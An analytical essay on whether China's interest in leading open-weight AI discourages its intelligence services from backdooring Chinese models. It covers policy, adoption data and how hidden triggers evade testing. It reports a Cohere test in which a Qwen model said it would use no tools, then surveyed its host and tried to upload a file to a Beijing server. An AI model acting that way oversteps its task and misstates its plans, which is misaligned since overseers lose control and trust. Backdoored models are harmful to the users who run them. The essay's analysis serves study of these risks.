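# Beijing's stake in open-source AI leadership and whether it deters sabotage of Chinese models

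## Why would Beijing's stake in open-source AI discourage sabotage?

Chinese companies publish many of the world's most widely used open-weight AI models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the year before March 2026, their models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026), by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, repeats this figure from Hugging Face. The Chinese state promotes these models as a source of international influence. But its intelligence services could also find it convenient to hide malicious behavior in models that run inside foreign companies and public bodies.

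Sabotaging Chinese models would put Beijing's lead in open-source AI at risk. Suppose a Chinese intelligence service had a lab hide a backdoor, or secret function, in a popular model, and somebody abroad found it. Users might then drop every Chinese model, including the clean ones, and Beijing would lose influence it had spent years building. On this argument, Beijing has good reason to leave the models alone. Even with that incentive, any particular model could still contain a backdoor.

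### Open weights and backdoors

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. DeepSeek V4, one of the largest Chinese models, has 1.6 trillion of them, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026). Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and modify it. People in China usually call such models "open-source" (*kai yuan*), but The Wire China notes that the term generally implies publishing the training data and code too. Chinese developers don't publish their training data, so AI professionals prefer the term "open-weight". The missing data matters to anyone looking for tampering, because they can examine the finished model but have no record of what it was trained on.

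A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays hidden until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound code for years and insert a security flaw only when a certain project name appears. Whoever plants a backdoor wants covert access, which here means any secret ability to obtain information from a system or make it act against its user.

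People often confuse backdoors with other complaints about Chinese AI, most commonly data collection by a hosted service. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can collect the user data passing through them without tampering with the model. Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that every request sent to a provider's servers includes the user's query, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words at a time for DeepSeek's V3 model. Running the same weights on a server outside China stops data from reaching the Chinese provider this way. This is why the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues, in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model.

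Political censorship differs from sabotage because Beijing requires it openly and anyone can observe it by asking a model a plain question. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that when researchers asked one of DeepSeek's models about Uyghur detention camps, it answered that there was no evidence they existed. A second model, derived from the first, answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Such censorship can mislead users, but it has no secret trigger and gives nobody access to a computer.

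Weak security is a different problem from deliberate sabotage. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques (wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training), compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. Fedasiuk treats this as a danger because it helps criminals. Criminals of any nationality can exploit the weakness, and it gives Beijing no exclusive access. The line between weak security and sabotage is less clear than the definitions suggest, though, because the difference is intent, which outsiders can seldom observe, and a careful saboteur might choose a flaw that looks like carelessness.

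### The labs and the law

The best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM), and MiniMax. The search company Baidu long kept its models closed but has since released the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. Developers whose success abroad the state promotes or benefits from can be called "champion labs". These companies have their own commercial reasons to keep customers' trust.

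Chinese law makes those commercial reasons less reassuring to outsiders. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", in the translation Fedasiuk quotes. A lab's managers could believe a backdoor would ruin their business and still have a legal duty to help.

This broad duty does not settle whether Beijing would have Chinese models sabotaged, although critics of Chinese AI sometimes treat it as if it did. The quoted words do not mention altering a product, so it is unclear whether the duty extends to sabotaging a model that foreigners will download. They also do not show whether any official has ever made such a request, or how far a prominent company could resist or delay one. Most importantly, the state's power to compel a lab is not evidence that it wants to use that power. But if a lab cannot reliably refuse,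 any dependable restraint has to come from the state, so the state's interests need examining.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this. The wording is a reconstruction and does not belong to any one advocate.

1. The Chinese state values its AI labs' standing abroad.
2. The discovery of a state backdoor would badly damage that standing.
3. Discovery is likely enough to matter to whoever makes the decision.
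4. The access that a backdoor would bring is worth less than the loss Beijing should expect.

The last premise compares the expected loss from planting a backdoor with the gain. Let *L* be the credibility stake, meaning what the Chinese state would lose if someone showed that a champion lab's model contained a state backdoor. Let *p* be the probability that this happens, and *G* the value of the access. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, so planting the backdoor is not worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. Even a large stake deters sabotage only if exposure is likely enough. If the chance of exposure were one in a hundred, the loss would have to be more than a hundred times the gain to deter anyone who reasoned this way.

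Beijing's interest in the labs' success is the best supported part of the argument, with evidence in official speeches, plans and institutions. Xi Jinping has promised to deepen open-source cooperation with other countries, and in July 2026 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists innovation at home, the spread of Chinese AI abroad without an export licence, and leverage over others as benefits Beijing gets from open models. Beijing's stake in the models' credibility covers only the benefits that depend on foreigners' trust, and some of the others would outlast a scandal. Chinese engineers would go on learning from each other's published models even if every foreign ministry in Europe stopped using them.

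How much Beijing would lose if sabotage were discovered depends partly on why people chose Chinese models. Developers in Indonesia "will always pick the cheapest one", a Jakarta think-tank researcher told The Wire China, which also found fewer qualms about Chinese AI in Southeast Asia than in the West. Such buyers might ignore a scandal, at least if it involved other people's data. Some governments are already wary enough to act without proof. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reported that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Each ban based on suspicion leaves Beijing with slightly fewer users to lose if a backdoor is later proven. The experience of other Chinese technology companies after security allegations is also relevant to how much a discovery would hurt.

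Discovery here means noticing that a model did something strange and showing convincingly who planted the behaviour and that it was deliberate. Hugging Face is full of files from anonymous uploaders, and by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models there, according to Fedasiuk. Almost anyone could therefore have made a malicious copy of a Qwen model. Even a flaw in Alibaba's own release might come from a rogue employee or from poisoned text that the lab unknowingly gathered from the internet. Each innocent explanation lowers *p*, because Beijing could offer it and some users would accept it. The relevant technical evidence is how often testers catch planted behaviour and whether they can trace it to an author.

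The argument is weakest where it compares what Beijing would gain from sabotage with what it would lose. Chinese intelligence does have less risky ways to get foreign data, such as hosted services, which supports the argument. But a backdoor would also reach organisations that avoid those services and run the model themselves, often because they have something to protect. Wide adoption also raises both the potential gain and the potential loss, since a model used in ten thousand offices is a greater diplomatic asset and a better place to hide a backdoor than a model used in ten.

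The argument also depends on treating "Beijing" as a single decision-maker that both gains and loses from sabotage. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, would gain the access, while much of the damage would fall on the labs, diplomats and the officials in charge of AI policy. The best evidence of whether the MSS gives any weight to that damage is how Chinese institutions have behaved in comparable cases.

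### What the public record contains

No one has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model. Viola Zhou reported this in August 2026 for Rest of World, a technology news site, according to a summary by Shopifreaks (*No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI*, 2026). Her article is probably *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models*, which a Hoover Institution reading list dates to 4 August.

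The closest thing to a counterexample came less than three months later, when Cohere was running security tests on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's newest models. Cohere asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead surveyed its host computer and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba Cloud storage in Beijing, as CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reported. Just before, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could have as many as 100 attempts a week.

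The details fit an accident better than sabotage, though the incident looks bad for Alibaba at first. Developers train such models on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. One researcher who reviewed the raw records concluded that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted anything, according to The Indian Express. Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere gave the model the start of a network command and let it fill in the address, which steers the model towards the behaviour being tested. Cohere replies that the original attempt happened without such help. Cohere sells its own models to governments and competes with Qwen, so it gains if buyers grow nervous about free Chinese alternatives.

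Other companies soon reproduced the behaviour. Colville writes in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newsletter of November 2026, that none of them ruled out a backdoor but each thought an accident more likely. Zenity Labs, a security firm, looked for a trigger for the model's contacts with a second Alibaba server, in Singapore, and found no clear one. A backdoor with no trigger would be a strange design, because it would activate at random, even when people were watching. These arguments are technical and would apply equally to a lab in Canada or France, so they don't support the idea that Beijing's interests hold its services back.

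So as of early November 2026, there was still no publicly known sabotage of Chinese models. That carries some weight, because some people have a strong motive to publicise a real case. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites a source familiar with US government discussions who described a push to highlight potential backdoors in Chinese models, and officials involved in such a push would have that motive. The Qwen episode also showed that outside firms will examine a suspicious result within days.

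But they could examine the behaviour only because it surfaced by itself. A competent backdoor would stay inactive under ordinary testing, and a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. Fedasiuk observes that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks. An intelligence service that was saving its access for a crisis might never have used it, leaving no victims and no incident to investigate. Even when odd behaviour appears, the cause can remain uncertain. Cohere says nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say whether the upload attempt was deliberate, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026).

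A clean testing record is weak evidence against a backdoor if testers would probably have missed it. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially sees a 10 percent chance that some major Chinese model contains a backdoor. If testers had a 90 percent chance of finding such a backdoor, their failure to find one should lower the estimate to about 1 percent. If they had a 20 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 8 percent.

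Beijing has to fear exposure only to the extent that testers can find backdoors, and the models' clean record is reassuring only to the same extent. Anyone who discounts that record because backdoors are so hard to find should also doubt that fear of discovery keeps the models clean.

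## How has the Chinese state promoted open-source AI?

The argument that Beijing would not sabotage Chinese models starts from the claim that it values their reputation abroad, and most of the evidence for this is in official documents. Chinese officials have written support for open source into national AI plans since at least 2017, well before any Chinese lab had a language model that foreigners wanted. Since then, they have changed what they mean by this support and whom they are trying to persuade.

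### From research policy to foreign policy

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017 with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan named "open-source and open" as one of its four basic principles. It asked companies, universities and research institutes to share their innovations with each other, and civilian and military researchers to do the same. The policy was for Chinese institutions, which the plan acknowledged had little international influence at the time. It mentioned foreign countries only briefly, in a line about taking part in global AI research and governance and making better use of resources worldwide. An earlier three-year plan, available in English from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had already supported open-source software and hardware platforms.

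The government continued to emphasize domestic science in its 2021 Five-Year Plan. It encouraged institutions to publish their code because it believed this sped up scientific and technological development, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) publication The Strategist.

By October 2023 open source had become part of China's diplomacy. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for the Belt and Road, Beijing's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN then sent it to the Secretary-General with the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The official text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), asked all countries to help make AI technologies "available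 to the public under open-source terms". It also called for aid to developing countries and objected to "exclusive groups" that stop others from developing AI. The state-run Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) made clear that this objection was aimed at the United States, contrasting the initiative with an American "blockade".

In the initiative, Beijing also declared that it opposed using AI to jeopardise other states' sovereignty, as well as the theft and illegal collection of personal information. A backdoor could violate these pledges. Such declarations are easy to make, and this one is no evidence that Chinese intelligence services feel bound by it. But it would make a discovered backdoor more embarrassing for Beijing, because foreign governments could quote the pledges in response.

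### The plans of 2025 and 2026

Official support became more detailed in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese open-weight AI famous. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Premier Li Qiang said China would share open-source technology and products more openly, according to a report on LINE Today. The conference also published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which is available on the Chinese foreign ministry's website. The plan calls on governments, companies and researchers worldwide to build cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms and shared technical documentation, with special attention to developing countries. But it supports the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology and does not define the term, so Chinese officials could later declare a powerful model sensitive without contradicting the plan.

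A month later the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI+" plan. The council told provincial governments and ministries to support open-source communities and develop projects with international influence. It also wanted universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and academics' professional recognition. In a passage on global cooperation, it promised to push for open-source, accessible AI technologies and to help Global South countries build their own capabilities. The domestic measures are better evidence of commitment than the diplomatic texts, since they change what Chinese students and academics are rewarded for. Local governments joined in too. Shanghai set a target of more than 200 high-quality open-source projects by 2027, according to China Daily's *Shanghai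 unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025).

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In it, Beijing aims to foster an open-source ecosystem for technological development, according to *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*, a summary for businesses by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. The summary also lists plans for a global AI organisation and for technology centres in the Global South. The domestic goal reads much like the 2021 one. However, DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, from a Stanford project that follows Chinese technology policy, notes that this was the first Five-Year Plan since Washington and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

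Xi himself urged all countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time (Xi 2026, *Full text*, the official English version of the speech). He made his specific offers to developing countries, which would get 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes over five years, and AI centres that China would develop with regional bodies such as the African Union. Thirty countries would also get access to a Chinese weather-warning system. None of these offers involved model weights, and Xi named no Chinese company or model.

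The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, published an eight-point action plan the same day. The ministry encourages countries to build international open-source AI communities together, as China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported. One of the eight initiatives is sharing the open-source ecosystem, and the others cover data, computing power, applications, training, standards, safety and ethics, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). Developing countries are again supposed to be the main beneficiaries.

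In these passages, Chinese officials committed to supporting communities, platforms and ecosystems, but did not promise to publish a particular model or to keep the most advanced ones open. The broader commitments are easier to support, and it is harder to show that Beijing has abandoned them. Still, over nine years officials turned open source from a way of organising Chinese research into something China offers to other countries, and China's leader has made that offer himself.

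### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing has also built an institution around this offer. According to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference, and foreign minister Wang Yi presided over its launch a year later, the day before Xi's speech. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 founding members as part of the Global South, a broad use of the term that includes Russia as well as Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan. A Chinese official privately told Chatham House that Beijing wants a far larger membership.

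WAICO's stated purpose is to help developing countries catch up in AI. The planning ministry's eight-point plan does not mention WAICO, but the consultancy Trivium China, in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". Chatham House argues that China also hopes to use developing countries' support to set international norms for AI, and that this effort would make little progress without Chinese models that people already want to use. If so, a scandal involving one of those models would also damage Beijing's diplomacy.

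In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a multilateral development bank that Beijing created more than a decade ago. They argue that China set up both institutions, before Washington or anyone else proposed an alternative, to supply something developing countries needed. The bank offered development finance, while WAICO mainly offers access to models. They add that financing a project involves a long approval process, whereas countries already have the models.

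This difference limits how much WAICO can do for Beijing. A development bank chooses its borrowers and can hold back later payments, but anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, whether or not their government has joined WAICO, and China cannot take the copy back. Members must therefore want other things from WAICO, such as training, computing power or a say in the rules, and they have to believe China will deliver them. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, suspects that China will deliver less than it did under the Belt and Road because it has less money to spend. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, finds the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, which had little success, but she wants to see a broader range of countries sign up before she is convinced.

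### Which of Beijing's motives depend on foreign trust?

Cheung and Wang describe support for open weights as a calculated response to China's shortage of computing power. According to a text they cite from the code-sharing site GitHub, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. They also note that the four biggest American technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals together invested less than $40 billion.

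Publishing weights helps Chinese labs cope with their chip shortage in two ways. Developers around the world improve and adapt the models at their own expense. Users can also run the models on their own machines, which eases the load on labs that struggle to serve customers and train new models with the same limited supply of chips (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). After a backdoor scandal, Beijing would keep the contributions of Chinese developers but lose those of foreigners who were afraid to run the models.

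Beijing also wants customers for Chinese chips, and this goal depends much less on foreign trust. Nvidia's dominance rests partly on CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, Chinese chipmakers can tune their own hardware and software to run it well. They need the help because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The State Council asked for better AI chips and the software to go with them in its AI+ plan. Huawei could continue this work even if every foreign customer stopped using Qwen, though its chips would probably be harder to sell abroad.

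Chinese scholars also give a domestic motive for promoting open-source AI. An institution that has a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut it off. Cheung and Wang say this makes open weights attractive to China's government, banks and armed forces. Domestic use also gives Beijing a reason, apart from its reputation, to keep the models clean. If Chinese ministries run the same published files as everyone else, a backdoor in those files would expose them too, and a foreign intelligence service that worked out the trigger could use it against them. Beijing could give its own agencies a clean version, but then more people would have to know about the backdoor.

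Spreading Chinese technical standards depends more on trust. In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, which Cheung and Wang translate in part, Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that countries which receive capable open models as a "digital public good" will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own. For example, a health ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model would probably also use Chinese tools to test the model and Chinese documentation to explain it. Its officials might then prefer international standards that match what they already have.

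Zhang is a scholar, not an official, so his article doesn't prove state policy. But the planning ministry's eight-point plan does pair open source with an initiative on aligning standards, which Fudan University describes as covering governance frameworks as well as technical specifications. Zhang's argument is more convincing for technical standards than for political norms. A ministry in another country that has built its software around a Chinese format will find it expensive to change, whatever it thinks of China. But using downloaded weights doesn't require it to adopt China's rules on censorship or data. A proven backdoor in a Chinese model would give governments a good reason to reject such rules, especially any on AI security.

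Goodwill in developing countries would suffer most if Chinese models were found to be sabotaged. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarises Beijing's message as a promise to be the open, cooperative partner that helps other countries build their own capabilities. He calls open-source models China's biggest selling point internationally. The message works partly because the most advanced American models are closed. The Chinese scholar Xiao complains in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that such gatekeeping leaves developing countries with fewer options. Webster thinks people who build on Chinese technology might come to view China more favourably. They would be unlikely to do so if they learned that the technology had been a way to spy on them.

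If a backdoor were discovered, Beijing would therefore lose most of the goodwill, much of its influence over rules, and the free labour of some foreign developers. It would keep the benefits to Chinese chipmakers and the ability to run models offline at home, so an estimate of the credibility stake should leave those two out.

Beijing could also lose its freedom to distribute the models. The United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and Washington withdrew it before it took effect. Zhang and Xu noted that this gap made Chinese models hard for American regulators to block. But by July 2026, people in Washington were discussing bans based on a model's country of origin, and proof of a backdoor would be the best argument for them.

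ASPI is more suspicious of Beijing's motives. In an introduction to its newsletter on Chinese AI, it argues that the Chinese state can exert control by opening up as well as by shutting down, because openness builds trust and gives China more leverage over the technology's foundations. Even on this reading, Beijing has good reason to protect that trust by not sabotaging Chinese models, at least until it wants to use the leverage.

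### What did Xi endorse?

Xi's speech included only one sentence on open source, and people have drawn very different conclusions from it. Quartz (2026) reported that he had framed China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. In *Regulating open source* (2026), Trivium China took the speech to mean that China "isn't going to walk away from open source". Trivium's Schaefer explained that Xi might want to keep supporting it because the popularity of Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology, particularly while there are no cheap, open American alternatives.

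Webster thinks people who heard Xi's call for openness as an unqualified endorsement of open weights were mistaken. Xi's phrase, "open source and openness" (*kaiyuan kaifang*), goes back to the 2017 plan, where it referred to open-source development and sharing technical advances in general. The plan's drafters could not have known that large language models were coming. Xi also followed his call for openness with a demand that AI be "secure and controllable". Webster connects this with a principle Xi stated in 2014, that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Chinese regulations on generative AI likewise require equal emphasis on development and security. Webster thinks Beijing wants both open models and control over them, and hasn't decided how to balance the two.

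Alex Colville, an ASPI analyst, reaches a similar conclusion in The Strategist from how officials use the phrase. He calls it a political slogan that covers research, software, data sets and other resources as well as models. In March 2026 the state news agency Xinhua applied it to AI chip design. He also points to a request in the Shanghai meeting's official statement that governments respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property, which he takes to mean that a company can keep a model closed if it needs the revenue. He argues that the slogan is vague enough for Beijing to stop the release of open models without appearing to break its word.

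Webster and Colville have the better textual argument. Sheehan supports them by pointing out that the 2023 initiative had a very similar line, and he had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open weights. He was also struck by the end of the speech, where Xi quoted an old saying about adapting to changing circumstances and then called for better measures against "loss of control". That phrase can refer to the state losing control, humans losing control of AI systems, or industrial accidents. None of these meanings implies that Beijing wants secret control over models abroad, so the speech is not evidence of an interest in backdoors.

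Xi's words can have practical effects even if he chose them for their vagueness. Sheehan notes that people throughout the Chinese system use Xi's statements to advance their own goals in everything from regulatory disputes to grant applications. Two days after the speech, Alibaba announced that Qwen3.8 would be open, although it had kept the previous version closed. Colville thinks Xi's call for openness was probably the reason. Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. At the same time, officials were talking to several companies about limits on the most advanced models.

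Whether Xi endorsed open weights in particular matters less for the question of sabotage, because on any of these readings he publicly associated himself with Chinese openness and told foreign governments that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". Any official who approved a backdoor would risk making him look like a liar. But if Beijing has kept the option of closing its best models, it could do so and then have less to lose from a scandal.

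### The labs had their own reasons

Commercial reasons, rather than state support, explain why Chinese labs began giving away their best models. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, seven years after the State Council made openness a basic principle. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that the company's managers changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosted services and partnerships. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups how open release could help them find investors and talent.

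Chinese AI companies still disagree, even internally, about whether to release open models. Technicians at Moonshot told Colville in May 2026 that its researchers favoured open models because of what they could build with them, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Chinese media described a similar dispute at Alibaba. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed, and Beijing has evidently tolerated this.

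Official promotion of these models therefore partly followed their success. The government had praised open source for years and subsidised AI development, but it made its most specific promises after R1 showed how much attention an open Chinese model could attract. Webster suspects that R1 surprised many Chinese officials too. The 2017 plan is weak evidence that the state has long been attached to today's labs. The commitments of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of its attachment, because by then officials knew what they were promoting and had seen foreigners adopt it.

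Zhipu's account also shows how much the labs' business abroad depends on trust. Li said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service. A backdoor in the published weights would leave Zhipu with nothing to offer people who already distrust it.

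## What influence do Chinese models bring, and how much of it rests on trust?

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face had just published its own count for the first seven months of the year, with about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. China's official trade-promotion council, CCPIT, publicised Qwen's lead three days later under the headline *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

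Download counts are a poor measure of what Beijing would lose in a backdoor scandal, though. They show how far the models have spread, but not who uses them or whether those users would stop using them.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

Alibaba's total is larger partly because it includes other platforms, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that the downloads came in the past six months, while CCPIT calls the total cumulative. CCPIT's account seems more likely, because Rai's would mean that other platforms supplied about a billion downloads or more in half a year.

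The number of derivatives, meaning models made by adapting an existing one, is just as uncertain. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, whereas Hugging Face counts 151,448. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model that tagged Qwen. Even on Hugging Face's lower August count, Qwen had nearly twice as many as Google, and developers were adding 180 to 210 a day, according to the August report as quoted by Constellation Research.

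Estimates of China's share of all downloads differ even more, including two from the same study. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) used internal Hugging Face records with duplicate downloads removed. It found that Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers 15.8 percent, figures that Stanford HAI cites. Both shares look low because about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. Among popular new models, the study's figures were 44.2 percent for Chinese developers and 27.9 percent for American developers, as The Decoder reported in *China wins the open model race*.

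*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the best comparison of language model downloads. It tracks about 1,500 language models and excludes image generators and other kinds of AI. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, about four-fifths of the Chinese total, so a backdoor in Qwen could directly affect far more users than one in Kimi or GLM.

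None of these figures is a count of users. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files, including requests by automated software. A bank that saves one copy of a model and runs it for a million customers adds one download, while a test program that fetches the model every night adds hundreds a year.

Download counts favour small models, which are easy to fetch and test. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all Hugging Face downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Models of that size can tag documents or improve a search engine, but few governments would base a national AI strategy on them.

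Traffic on routing services is closer to actual use. OpenRouter forwards developers' requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens, or small pieces of text, that each model processes. Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent of its tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some months of 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share at 72.7 percent in January 2026, but they compare only the ten most-used open models each month. The Chinese share of all OpenRouter usage, including closed models, had passed 50 percent by mid-2026, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

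DeepSeek had 27 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished in August 2026. The article called DeepSeek the most-used AI model in the world on that basis, but OpenRouter's data can't support the claim because it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run Qwen on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and many seem to do so for the price. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as traffic moved to cheaper Chinese models.

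American companies also use Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, notes that Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service chatbots. It also repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That estimate deserves little weight, because an investor mostly meets start-ups seeking investment.

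### Governments that build on Chinese models

Government projects matter more to Beijing's diplomacy than anonymous downloads, because officials have publicly backed them. AI Singapore, a national research programme, used Qwen to build a version of Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. In Japan, the e-commerce company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3 with government backing. Japan is a military ally of the United States and has long been wary of Beijing, so its support for the project is weak evidence that Japanese officials trust China, though it is good evidence that DeepSeek's model was useful.

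These governments have also kept other options open. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have used both American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country. A team that has adapted one base model to Thai or Indonesian already has the language data and experience to adapt another. Singapore could therefore probably drop Qwen with moderate effort.

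A discovered backdoor would embarrass these governments as well as Beijing. Their engineers would have to find out whether their additional training had removed the planted behaviour, and their ministers would have to explain why a national project had relied on the model. The governments might well be angrier than a private company that could quietly switch to another model.

Malaysia's experience suggests that even without a backdoor, Beijing's influence over such projects can be weak. In 2025 the government announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, according to Sharma. Washington had objected to Huawei's products for years, so the episode is weak evidence about attitudes to DeepSeek. But it shows that a government can want Chinese AI and still give way when the United States objects. Proof of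 a backdoor in a Chinese model would make such objections much easier for American diplomats to make.

### Goodwill

Goodwill is the benefit that depends most directly on trust and the hardest to measure. An ordinary opinion poll cannot isolate the effect of AI models. If Brazilians think better of China this year than last, the reason might be Chinese electric cars or anger at American tariffs, and some of them may use products built on Qwen without knowing it. A convincing test would compare similar people who liked a Chinese tool, only some of whom had learned it was Chinese.

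Adoption figures can't replace such a test, because people can use a Chinese model and still dislike the Chinese state. Pierre Baque runs Neural Concept, which sells AI design software to manufacturers. He told Nikkei Asia that many manufacturers in Europe and the United States use Chinese open-weight models because they don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI with critical data. These firms want to keep their designs off an American company's servers, which doesn't show that they view Beijing favorably.

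Known political censorship has not deterred foreign users either, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. They might not tolerate a backdoor, though. A company that uses Qwen to answer hotel booking questions may never run into the censorship, but it would have good reason to fear a backdoor.

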